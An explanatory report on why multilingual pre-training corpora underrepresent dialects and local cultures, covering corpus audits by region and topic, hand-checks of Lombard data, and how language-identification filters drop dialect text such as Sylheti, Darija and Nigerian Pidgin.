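# Dialect and culture gaps in multilingual pre-training for low-resource languages

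## What multilingual pre-training is and what a coverage gap means

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Multilingual pre-training is the first and largest stage in building one that handles many languages. Developers train the model to predict text from a very large collection in dozens or hundreds of languages, and it picks up grammar, vocabulary and facts in the process. Most of what it can later write about how people in a particular district talk, cook or marry comes from that text. A coverage gap exists when the training data, and therefore the model, represent a dialect, an idiom or a local culture poorly, even if the model writes the language well.

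Developers assemble the text in a fairly standard sequence. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, copies public web pages. In language identification, an automatic classifier labels each page or line by language and sorts it into a collection. Filters remove spam, duplicates and text that scores badly on a quality measure. A tokenizer cuts the remaining text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. The developer then sets each language's share of the mix. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token across the whole mix, and training adjusts its internal numbers slightly after each error. Post-training turns the result into an assistant, using sample instructions paired with good answers, and ratings of the model's replies.

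Most languages get only a small share of the pre-training mix. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese model family called Ling, reports that a multilingual corpus of about thirty languages made up 4% of the pre-training data. Ling's developers also found that text in Romance and Germanic languages did less harm to the model's Chinese and English than text from certain other families, which needed more careful balancing. Small projects also have to choose proportions, but with less text to work with. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), which presents a corpus and model for eleven South African languages, reports that the developers tried capping English and Afrikaans at a quarter of the training text each, then returned to the natural proportions to keep as much good text as possible.

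### Languages, dialects and locales

A low-resource language has little usable digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), an interview with the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, contrasts Swahili, which has some 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but extensive documentation. Sources apply the label differently. In the Stanford white paper *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues class Welsh as low-resource too, because its text collections are modest. They credit its good digital tools to government support.

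A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own vocabulary, grammar or pronunciation. The standard variety is the one that schools, governments and most publishers use, so it dominates written text. A locale pairs a language with a region, such as Arabic in Morocco. An idiom is a set phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words, such as "kick the bucket", which means "die".

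Most resource counts treat each language as a whole, so they can miss that a dialect of a well-resourced language is itself low-resource. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) places Arabic in the highest of four resource levels, with French and Japanese. But most formal Arabic writing is in Modern Standard Arabic, which hardly anyone speaks at home. Moroccans speak Darija, which has its own grammar, much of its own vocabulary and no settled spelling, and is often written online in Latin letters mixed with digits. Bengali ranks lower than Arabic, but its standard variety still has newspapers, schoolbooks and a sizeable Wikipedia. People around Sylhet, in north-eastern Bangladesh, speak a variety that some linguists class as a separate language and that its speakers write much less often. Pava and colleagues observe that usually only the dominant form of a language is digitised,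 which can exclude large numbers of its speakers.

### Culture in four parts

Researchers need a working definition of culture before they can look for it in a corpus. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sorted 20 tests of cultural competence by how each treats culture. The knowledge category covers facts, traditions and symbols that a person can recall. Preference covers shared moral, social and political attitudes, usually measured by surveys. Dynamics covers how people make meaning in a particular situation, through talk, stories and manners. Bias covers the stereotypes that a model's output repeats or strengthens.

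A wedding can involve knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias. Knowledge includes what the groom's family brings to the bride's house, and preference includes whether the couple ought to consult an uncle first. Dynamics includes how a nephew words a refusal to that uncle. A model shows bias if it describes the village ceremony as backward.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that most prominent tests measure only knowledge and preference. They object that such tests often treat a country as one culture and its customs as a fixed list. The objection is fair, but lists of facts are also the easiest thing to count in a corpus or score on a test. Most of the available numbers therefore concern knowledge, and there is less evidence on manners and social situations.

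### How uneven the web is, and how model performance follows

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, although only about one person in twenty grows up speaking it, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). Languages of wealthy countries also have a large presence online, while those spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have a small one, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), the World Bank study behind that note, adds that English makes up a disproportionate share of the high-quality text used to train leading models. The number of addresses is a crude measure because a one-line page counts as much as a book. It also cannot separate a dialect from its standard variety, so it misses imbalances within a language.

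Lower-resource languages often have no data to count. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) estimate that data is easily available for around 1,500 of 7,000 languages. They also note that requests can be slower and more expensive even in languages that are included, because ChatGPT's tokenizer split the same content into many more tokens in non-Latin scripts.

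Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper on building models for low-resource languages, describes a digital divide in which most major models underperform outside English, fit local cultural contexts badly and remain out of reach in parts of the Global South. The paper traces the problem to a shortage of text in any form and a shortage of text that represents the language and its speakers well. It describes three main responses: very large models covering a hundred languages or more, regional models covering ten to twenty, and models for a single language. Machine translation can produce raw text cheaply but may lose precision and cultural understanding.

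Zhang and colleagues measured the gap by giving roughly 80 models exam questions that need no local knowledge, in English and 13 other languages, and estimating ability on a log-odds scale. Models scored on average 1.22 units below their own English level in Telugu and Nepali, the two least-resourced languages, and 0.54 units below it in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French. At those averages, a model that gets a question right 70% of the time in English would get it right about 41% of the time in Telugu or Nepali and 58% of the time in the better-resourced group. The correlation with resource level was strong (0.84), though across only 13 languages. The study excluded any model that scored 35% or less on any part of the test, so the true drop for weak models is probably steeper.

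Those figures measure skill in a language. A model can also lack knowledge of a place, and *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. It gave eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics, each written in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá and each asked about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In English, the models averaged 49–50% on Britain and the United States but 20% on Nigeria. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered the Nigerian score by a further 9 points, so missing facts lowered scores more than weak language skills did.

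Official statistics are a narrow kind of fact, however, and 81 of the Nigerian items came from a single survey report. When the same team asked its best model English questions about all 54 African countries, the model scored 26% on statistics and 96% on culture. Scores on culture depend heavily on which facts a test asks for. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and separated regional facts documented in English reference works from those found mainly in local sources, such as facts about folk practices and village cooking. Four leading commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on the local facts. An AI model, GPT-5.5, did the sorting and matched human annotators on 76% of a sample, so the division between the two groups is somewhat imprecise.

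A model's fluency in a language can hide gaps in its knowledge of the culture. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Abdulmumin, Yimam and Muhammad (2026) found that most models lacked the cultural knowledge even when questioned in English, and that switching to Igbo mainly reduced the quality of their language. Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* and concluded that language coverage and cultural competence often diverge.

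### Three causes that look alike

Suppose a man in a village near Sylhet asks a chatbot, in the speech of his district, what his family should bring to the bride's house before the wedding. The chatbot answers in flawless standard Bengali and describes what a family in Dhaka would bring. He cannot tell from the answer alone which of three things went wrong.

Perhaps nobody wrote the custom down where a crawler could reach it. Families pass such things on by talking, and when they do write, they often use private message groups. Pava and colleagues describe a loop that keeps many languages in this position. People who lack keyboards, fonts and other tools for their language write little of it online, and developers cannot build the tools without that text. If the text does not exist, better filters and longer training will not help, and someone has to ask people in the district.

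A coverage gap can also arise when the text exists but the pipeline loses it. For example, someone might describe a family wedding in a blog post, spelling the words as they sound. The crawler copies the page, but a classifier trained on standard spelling labels it as another language, or a filter scores it as badly written Bengali and drops it. The post is still in the crawl archive, so a developer can recover it by changing the software, without collecting new text.

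The remaining possibility is that the model trained on the post but cannot use it. A single mention among trillions of tokens may not be stored, or it may be stored but not recalled when the young man asks his question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It tested storage by giving a model the original passage up to the missing name or date and having it supply the rest, and tested recall by asking ordinary questions about the same fact in several wordings. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Writing it out recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. Wikipedia is about the best-represented text in training data, so the storage figure can't be applied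 to a blog post in Sylheti. The recall failures are more worrying because they were most common for little-known facts.

A model may also have learned the local answer but default to a foreign one. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange, but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Across seven models, all now old, naming the country usually raised scores by more than ten points. For the young man near Sylhet, adding the name of his district to the question might be enough, which would mean the custom was already in the training data.

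Another common check is to ask the same question in English, but a model can fail in both languages because the text never existed, because a filter removed it, or because the model stored the information and cannot recall it. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian cultural understanding, counts failure in both English and the local language as a deficit of cultural knowledge, and such failures were the most common kind. Romanou and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent. They found that 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language on 13.6% of regional questions, with especially high shares for Ghana and Nigeria. Their test is multiple-choice, and a model can often recognise an answer it could not produce, so guessing-level scores suggest that the models lack these facts. The scores don't show whether anyone ever wrote the facts down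 online.

Researchers also disagree about how often a model has the knowledge but has trouble retrieving it. Zhang and colleagues compared the English advantage on culturally neutral questions with the English advantage on cultural ones. After subtracting general language skill, they found that the local language gave better access to cultural knowledge in 98% of model-language pairs, and they conclude that weak language skills often mask knowledge the model has. Afolabi and colleagues found almost no masking. When they kept the question in Yorùbá and let models answer in English, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. Differences between the studies probably explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used exam questions in languages with a fair amount of text and excluded the weakest models, while Afolabi and colleagues asked about Nigerian statistics, which are scarce online in any language.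 The measure Zhang and colleagues used also compares two ways of asking, so it cannot show that a given fact is in the model at all. Results for a dialect with very little text would probably be closer to those for the Nigerian statistics, though neither study tested such a dialect.

A model's answers alone cannot identify the cause of a gap, so the work has to begin with an audit of the training data. The audit counts what the corpus holds by region, dialect and topic, then traces what each processing step removed. The next step is to test the model in the dialect, with questions its speakers wrote. Comparing several developers' models helps locate the cause, because a gap they all share suggests a problem with the web they all crawl, while a gap in only one suggests a problem with that developer's choices. Training is the last step, after any new text and speech has been collected. Collecting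 it is slow and takes a lot of effort from speakers, so it makes sense only once the audit has shown that the material is really missing.

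## Auditing a corpus by region, dialect and cultural topic

Web corpora usually come sorted by language and little else. The label "Bengali" covers a Dhaka newspaper, a Kolkata cooking blog and a page machine-translated from English, so a count of Bengali documents doesn't show how much of each kind the corpus contains. An audit labels pages by where they come from, which variety of the language they use and what they are about. Software can do this roughly for billions of documents, while a speaker of the language can do it carefully for a few hundred.

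Some of the work, such as comparing document counts by dialect, takes only a few minutes if the corpus already has dialect labels. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) turned nearly 100 snapshots of the web into 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages, and it labels a few dialects separately. The corpus has 62 million documents in Standard Arabic, 2.4 million in Moroccan Arabic and about 850,000 in Egyptian Arabic. It is surprising that Moroccan Arabic has more documents than Egyptian Arabic, because Egypt has roughly three times Morocco's population. The difference may have as much to do with how the classifier separates dialect from Standard Arabic as with what people write.

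### Labelling 30.9 billion documents

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) annotated all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb, with much more than language codes. They did this to compare what the text contains with what tests of cultural competence measure.

They first assigned each document a country using only its web address. The software looks for an explicit setting in the address, such as "country=ca", then checks a table of 1.3 million known sites and site sections, and finally falls back on hints such as "/en-gb/" or a national ending such as ".fr". It ignores national endings that companies worldwide use, such as ".tv" and ".ai". To build the table, the team pooled evidence from past crawls, including the language codes that pages declare, and kept a site only when at least 70% of the evidence pointed to one country.

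This assigned a country to 25.61% of the documents. Most of the documents without a country are in English. *FineWeb + FineWeb-2 with served-from region annotations* (Al-Ghussin, 2026) reports a rate of 57.2% for an earlier version that included only a small sample of English. Subtracting one release from the other shows that only about 19% of the added English documents received a country. Coverage of other languages is therefore much higher than 25.61%.

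Nobody knows how accurate the country labels are. Al Ghussin and colleagues checked samples of them, and among the labels they rated most reliable, 41% matched the locale declared by the page and 22% matched the country of the server. Neither the locale nor the server is a good standard for accuracy. For example, a Moroccan newspaper may rent a server in France. The labels also describe websites, not writers, and identify only the country, so pages from Sylhet and Dhaka are both labelled Bangladesh.

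Next, to find out what the pages in each locale are about, the team sampled up to 10,000 documents from every locale with at least 500 usable ones. A model converted each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and an algorithm grouped the documents into topics. The algorithm ran on each locale separately so that pages from the United States would not determine the topics for Malawi. This produced 801,344 topics across 5,954 locales and 297 languages.

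The team then matched the topics to 14 categories from a published taxonomy of culture. Some are close to the knowledge and preference categories described earlier: concepts, knowledge, artefacts, norms and morals, and four kinds of values. Two concern language (dialects and styles), and the rest concern social life (relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics). Software divided each topic among all 14 categories according to how similar its embedding was to that of each category's written description. A language model reviewed nearly every assignment and changed 7.1% of them. Some of the results are odd, such as restaurant dining in the United States going under concepts and sports media in Egypt under context. Averaging over a locale's documents gives its cultural profile, a set of 14 shares that add up to one.

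Finally, two of the researchers catalogued 277 cultural benchmarks, 212 of them missing from earlier surveys, and recorded the categories, languages and regions each one tests. They could then check, for each combination of category and region, whether at least 50 documents in the corpus covered it and whether any benchmark tested it.

### Thin evidence and missing tests

At the scale of world regions, such as the Caribbean or Central Asia, all 266 cells had more than 50 documents, but 56 of them (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean had no benchmark for 11 of the 14 categories, and Central America had none for 10.

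No world region is absent from the corpus, but 50 documents is a very low threshold for a region of tens of millions of people, and the amount of text per region varies by a factor of more than 100. Such thin, uneven coverage is harder to notice than a missing region because no cell is empty.

An earlier version of the same analysis found blanks, including the whole of the Caribbean. They disappeared when the team used all of the English text instead of a sample of about one document in 50. English documents from Caribbean sites rose from 1.4 million to 66.5 million. An auditor who works from a sample can easily mistake an effect of the sampling for a gap in the corpus. However, the Caribbean's main languages other than English still had only 3.6 million documents, about 5% of the region's text. In Central Asia, by contrast, local main languages supply 76% of the text.

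Gaps also appear at the level of single locales, where 26.5% of cells had both corpus text and a benchmark, 63.9% had only text, 1.9% had only a benchmark and 7.7% had neither. Chichewa, the most widely spoken language of Malawi, had 546 documents from Malawian sites and fell short in all 14 categories, with no benchmark for any of them. Larger languages also lack benchmarks. Bosnian in Bosnia has 3 million documents but no benchmark aimed at the country, and British English, the largest locale with 1.33 billion documents, has none for 8 of the 14 categories.

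The figure of 7.7% for cells with neither text nor a benchmark needs caution, because the matching step spreads topics thinly over all 14 categories. If Chichewa's 546 documents are spread evenly, each category gets 39, which is under the threshold. A locale will tend to pass in every category if it has more than about 700 documents and fail in every category if it has fewer. In effect, the test measures how much text a locale has and reveals little about which parts of its culture are missing. A check by Al Ghussin and colleagues supports this. When they assigned each topic wholly to its best category, the share of cells with neither text nor a benchmark rose to 37.6%.

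### Comparing countries that share a language

A corpus sorted only by language hides any difference between, say, Indian and American English. To measure such differences, Al Ghussin and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two sets of shares and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For profiles P and Q with average M, it is:

JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a profile lies from the average. It is the sum of each category's share multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the category's average share.

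Suppose there are only two categories, food and religion. Country A's pages are 55% food and 45% religion, and country B's are the reverse, so the average is 50–50. For country A, KL is 0.55 × log₂(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.50), or 0.0756 − 0.0684 = 0.0072. Country B's KL is the same by symmetry, so the mean is also 0.0072. Its square root is about 0.085, so a ten-point shift between two categories produces a distance that looks small.

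The distance between Arabic from Egypt and Arabic from Morocco was 0.079, slightly less than in this example. Indian and American English were 0.071 apart, and Chinese from the mainland and Taiwan 0.047. To estimate the distance that chance alone could produce, the team randomly split each locale's documents in half and compared the halves, 50 times per locale. In 95% of cases the distance was below 0.0019, about one-fortieth of the Arabic distance.

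Chance doesn't explain the differences. They also persisted when the team scrambled the category labels at the rate humans had disagreed with them, although the ranking of the five highlighted pairs held in only 44–59% of runs. The Arabic result is probably weak evidence about dialect, because FineWeb2 files much Moroccan and Egyptian dialect text under separate codes. The comparison is therefore likely to be mostly between Standard Arabic on Egyptian sites and Standard Arabic on Moroccan ones. Random halves of a locale also contain the same websites. If one large site supplies most of a country's text, both halves will resemble that site, and the noise floor will be low even though the profile describes a single publisher.

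### Weak labels and dominant websites

The median locale drew on 116 sites, but in 34% of the locales more than half of the documents came from one site. In 83 locales, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine-translated pages. When all of a country's text comes from one portal, a cultural profile based on that text describes the portal rather than the country.

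For small languages, the dominant site is often religious. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of the 1,868 language and script combinations in their corpus, more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. In another large web corpus, *HPLT 3.0* (2025), biblical pages make up more than half of the documents in as many as 25 languages, many of them African. Scripture is fluent and carefully edited, but it is a translation and contains nothing about local weddings or markets.

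A Wikipedia edition can contain less usable text than its article count suggests. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) found that removing articles with identical text eliminated almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition. Many of the deleted articles consisted of a single word meaning "reference". Near-duplicates made up a further 28% of all non-English articles, largely in editions that bots had written. An audit that counts documents without removing copies will considerably overstate how much text such languages have.

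The category labels are less reliable than the document counts. Two annotators sorted 100 topics into the 14 categories without seeing the automatic labels, and they agreed only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They reached a consensus on 85 topics. The similarity method matched that consensus in 18.8% of cases, and the language model's review raised this to 22.4%. Picking categories at random would match about 7%. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore describe their cultural results as exploratory. The dataset is reasonable evidence that Malawi has very little Chichewa text, but not that the text neglects norms and morals in particular.

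### Reading Lombard by hand

Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, instead read samples of Lombard text. Lombard has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland and no agreed spelling. Its varieties include Milanese in the west and those of Brescia and Bergamo in the east. The paper's title is an eastern Lombard proverb, roughly "who is born from the log smells of wood", which they compare to "garbage in, garbage out".

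A native speaker of Brescian drew 100 random examples from each corpus and tagged each one as correct, correct but short, boilerplate, wrong language or not language at all. In collections of paired translations, the annotator could also tag an example as a wrong translation. When a bot-written template recurred, the annotator counted its first appearance as correct and the rest as boilerplate. The scheme is simple enough for another team to copy in a few days.

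The Lombard part of *HPLT 3.0* has 1.6 million entries, but only 12% of the sample was good text, and most of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. The share of good text was 7% in CulturaX, a widely used web corpus, and 45% in Glot500, a collection covering some 500 languages. It was 1% in the translation dataset NLLB, which lists 8.7 million pairs of Lombard and English sentences. These figures are approximate because the samples were of 100. A measured 12% fits a true share between about 7% and 20%, so most of the Lombard material in HPLT 3.0 is unusable, and the same is true of CulturaX. A measured 45% fits a true share between about 35% and 55%, so it is unclear whether most of the Lombard material in Glot500 is usable.

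The researchers then used a classifier and a partial check by hand to sort the Lombard examples by spelling system, which largely follows variety. They found almost no usable text in the eastern varieties. OLDI Seed, a training set translated by volunteers and experts, was 99–100% correct but had no eastern spellings in the sample. In FLORES+, the standard translation benchmark, the eastern share was 11–17%. CulturaX had 98% eastern spelling, but 93% of its sample was boilerplate, nearly all of it bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and railway stations. An automatic count of varieties would have missed this and recorded CulturaX as an excellent source of Eastern Lombard.

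There was only one annotator, many examples were too short to assign to a variety, and some spelling systems are meant to cover all of Lombard, so the variety shares are less certain than the quality figures. The annotator's background supports the main finding, since someone from Brescia is unlikely to overlook text in eastern varieties.

### Choosing a method and running a small audit

An automatic audit is good for comparing thousands of locales because it applies one method to all of them, and it reveals dominant websites and missing benchmarks that nobody would find by reading. It cannot reliably distinguish a blog from a machine translation, and country labels can't show whether a district or its dialect appears. People can answer those questions by reading the text, but different readers give different answers. When two annotators checked Czech text for *HPLT 3.0*, one marked 34% of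 it as unnatural and the other 1%.

A random sample is also weak evidence that a corpus lacks something. If a reader finds no Sylheti in 100 random documents, the true share could still be as high as about 3%. In the Bengali part of FineWeb2, which has 15 million documents, that would be some 450,000 documents. A team therefore has to search specifically for rare content instead of relying on a random sample.

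A small team doesn't need to build elaborate software either. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent investigate 26.5 million Slovak documents for under $3 a run. It found a content farm that made up 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and a native speaker confirmed six of its seven findings. But the same model produced more confirmed findings than any run of the agent when it just read 300 documents with low language-identification scores, for about $1. A team of two or three people could approach the wedding question from Sylhet as follows.

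1. Download the documents for one locale. *FineWeb-CLaR-region* lists the addresses of 7.9 billion documents by locale, with identifiers for fetching the text, and *FineWeb-CLaR-culture* has up to 10,000 documents per locale with the text included. Add a sample of Bengali pages that have no country label, because a personal blog often has a ".com" address.
2. Count documents and words for each website, and read a few pages from the 20 largest. Record how much comes from content farms, scripture, Wikipedia templates and copies, then set that material aside.
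3. Draw 100 of the remaining documents at random, and another 100 with low language-identification scores. Report the two groups separately, since only the random one can support an estimate for the whole collection.
4. Have two speakers, at least one of them from the district, tag every document for quality, variety and topic without seeing its address. Both should tag the same documents, and they should discuss their disagreements before anyone quotes a percentage.
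5. Ask the speakers for about 50 dialect words, idioms and names of customs, each in several spellings, and search the whole collection for them. Read the hits, because a word may also occur in the standard variety or in a neighbouring language.
6. Save each useful rule, such as a list of content-farm addresses, and run it again on the next release. Šuppa and colleagues could check all 26.5 million Slovak documents in 0.7 seconds because their rules used only information already stored with each document.

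If the search finds descriptions of the custom, the team can examine the model. If it finds none, the next step is to search the raw crawl before collecting new material.

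## Tracing where dialect text is lost before and during pre-training

Searching the raw crawl can show that dialect text existed and is missing from the corpus, but not which step removed it. To find the step, a team can gather about 200 pages that speakers have confirmed as dialect and 200 in the standard variety, similar in subject and length, and run both sets through the corpus builder's own software, counting how many of each remain after each step. If language identification keeps 180 of the standard pages and 60 of the dialect pages, the classifier is the first thing to examine. This test is possible for FineWeb2 because Penedo and colleagues published their code and a version of the dataset from before filtering. Outsiders studying a commercial model can usually test only its tokenizer.

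### Speech, private messages and unexpected spelling

Some dialect text never reaches a crawler. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, observe that people increasingly write languages reputed to be unwritten, such as the Zapotec languages of Mexico, on social media and in messaging apps. Privacy rules and platform contracts keep most researchers from accessing this text, so its volume is hard to estimate. Since no test of a corpus can reveal this loss, the quickest check is to ask 20 or so speakers where they write in the dialect. If they all name private groups, searching the crawl further won't help. If some name public blogs or forums, the team can look for those addresses in the crawl's index.

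Public text can still be lost if its writers use a script or spelling that the software does not handle. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) converted Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Serbian sentences from Cyrillic into Latin letters and gave them to four language classifiers. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of a label's texts that are correct) and recall (the share of a language's texts that the classifier finds). Scores were close to perfect on the original sentences, but after the conversion three of the classifiers scored zero in all four languages. All four classifiers scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic script. Removing accents lowered scores less, and most scores in Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese stayed above 0.80.

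Software made these conversions by fixed rules, whereas real writers spell less consistently. Still, the result suggests that Moroccan Darija written in Latin letters and digits may be filed under unrelated languages. Anyone searching a crawl for dialect words should include Latin spellings and check those languages' collections too.

### Language identification on real web pages

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples which short sequences of letters are typical of each language. For small languages those examples are mostly religious, so a classifier trained on scripture may have to recognise a post about a family wedding. Developers often test it on clean, professionally translated sentences, which hides the problem.

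*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) instead built a test from web pages. More than 80 volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, marked passages in languages they speak. The test, released in January 2026, has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, 78 of which have at least 100 lines. The table compares average F1 scores, out of 100, on this test and on the translated sentences in FLORES+. Each average includes only the languages the classifier covers.

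| Classifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID | CommonLID languages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 |

Every classifier did worse on web text, but the two tests contain different languages, so messier text doesn't fully explain the drop. The rows aren't a fair ranking either, because CLD2's score leaves out many of the hardest languages, which it doesn't cover. When the team pooled all its tests and kept only 76 languages that seven of the classifiers share, GlotLID scored highest with 91.6, followed by CLD2 with 84.7.

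The CommonLID scores are probably too high for dialects. The team had to use existing classifiers to find pages for volunteers to label, so text that those classifiers miss entirely had little chance of entering the test. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues call this a key limitation, but asking volunteers to read random web pages until they found their own language would have been impractical. Of the 2,137 lines that volunteers labeled differently, 1,270 had conflicting Arabic labels, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian. Many short sentences are correct in both, so there may be no single right label.

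### Why a larger relative wins

A classifier's choice depends on how well a text fits each language and on the prior probability assigned to each language. Dent and colleagues give an example in which English makes up 40% of all text and a rare language makes up one text in a million. Suppose a text fits the rare language 100 times better, with a probability of 0.01 against 0.0001 for English. Multiplying fit by frequency gives 0.00004 for English and 0.00000001 for the rare language, so the classifier chooses English, which scores 4,000 times higher. Developers can weaken this effect by training on a more balanced sample, but the classifier will then mislabel many texts in other languages as the rare language.

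The effect appears in practice between closely related languages. Tichý and Libovický collected sentences that are correct in two languages, with help from native speakers and advanced students. GlotLID labelled 83% of the shared Czech and Slovak sentences as Czech, and OpenLID labelled 91% as Czech. GlotLID also labelled 97% of the shared Portuguese and Galician sentences as Portuguese. The bias depends on the classifier, however, because fastText labelled 62% of the Czech and Slovak sentences as Slovak. A dialect shares even more sentences with its standard variety than these languages share with each other, so much dialect writing is probably labelled as the standard variety.

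A dialect page that the classifier labels as the standard language stays in the corpus unless the classifier's confidence is too low. FineWeb2 sets the minimum confidence for each language one standard deviation below the median, and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.9. For example, if pages labelled Bengali had a median confidence of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the minimum would be 0.80, and a Sylheti post labelled Bengali with a confidence of 0.70 would be dropped. For Swahili, the best-performing threshold was around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages.

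Text in varieties related to English can be lost even earlier. FineWeb2 started from the 60% of documents that an English classifier had rejected, so it excluded any Nigerian Pidgin page that the classifier had labeled as English. Such errors are plausible, since Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin from a filter for English when cleaning their own data because the filter flagged too many genuine Pidgin lines.

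To measure these losses, a team should record the label and confidence that the classifier gives each of its 200 confirmed dialect pages. The labels show which neighbouring collections to search, and the confidence scores show how many pages a lower threshold would recover.

### When false matches outnumber real pages

Lowering the threshold lets in more false matches, and when a dialect is rare, these can outnumber the real pages even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose a dialect appears on one page in a million, and a classifier finds 95% of those pages but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. A crawl of a billion pages contains 1,000 pages in the dialect, of which the classifier finds 950. It also flags about 100,000 pages in other languages, so its precision is 950 out of roughly 101,000, or less than 1%. For half of the flagged pages to be real, the classifier could wrongly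 flag only about one page in a million. A collection can therefore end up like the Lombard ones, with far more text in neighbouring languages than in the dialect it is meant to contain.

Narrowing the search can greatly improve precision. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 real pages are among 10 million pages from sites in one country. The same classifier would find 855 real pages and make about 1,000 false matches. Precision would rise to 46%, but the search would exclude one real page in ten. Dent and colleagues argue for using context in this way because a language that is rare worldwide can be common on a particular site or in a particular group. They note that the older classifier CLD2 accepts hints such as the web address or the expected languages, which newer ones like fastText cannot easily use.

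### What UniLID and KréyoLID change

A newer classifier, UniLID, is easier to extend to a missing dialect. For each language, it keeps a separate table of how often each word fragment occurs (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026, *What Language is This?*). To label a text, UniLID finds the most probable way to split it into fragments under each table, multiplies the fragments' probabilities and picks the language with the highest result. It treats all languages as equally common. Adding Sylheti would require one new table and no retraining of the others.

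UniLID also needs few labelled examples. On a balanced test of 235 languages, it reached 69% accuracy with five samples per language and 89% with 25, while fastText reached 10.5% with five. On a test of 1,940 languages, UniLID made about 2.0 false matches per 100,000 samples on average, against 2.7 for fastText trained on the same data. At UniLID's rate, the billion-page search above would produce about 20,000 false matches instead of 100,000, and precision would still be under 5%.

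Across 14 regional varieties of French, Spanish, Portuguese, English and the Bosnian-Croatian-Montenegrin-Serbian group, UniLID raised average F1 from fastText's 0.53 to 0.72. The published group averages imply that at least three-quarters of this gain came from Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin. Those three labels had little training data and few test examples, and fastText scored zero on all of them. A simpler baseline from the benchmark's organisers beat UniLID on the varieties of French and on the Bosnian-Croatian-Montenegrin-Serbian group, although its task was easier because it only had to choose within one group. UniLID also performs worse than fastText once more than about 10% of a text is corrupted, which matters for a dialect without settled spelling.

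*KréyoLID* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2025) finds text in French-based Creoles by filtering documents on their vocabulary, which avoids classifying most pages. An earlier web corpus had as few as 49 pages in one of these languages, Réunion Creole. The program uses a list of words that are common in one Creole and rare in French. It keeps documents that contain at least five different words from the list, removes those with too many words from a second list typical of spam, and ranks the rest.

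On a test of 9,800 French Wikipedia articles and 200 in French Guianese Creole, the program found 79% of the Creole articles and wrongly kept four French ones. It took half a second, while GlotLID found 91% but took over 200 times as long. Requiring only three words raised the program's recall to 88% but let in 38 French articles. Restricted to three plausible languages, GlotLID found every Creole article with no false matches, although it had probably seen Wikipedia text in training. An ordinary classifier may therefore be good enough if a team already knows which few languages a site uses.

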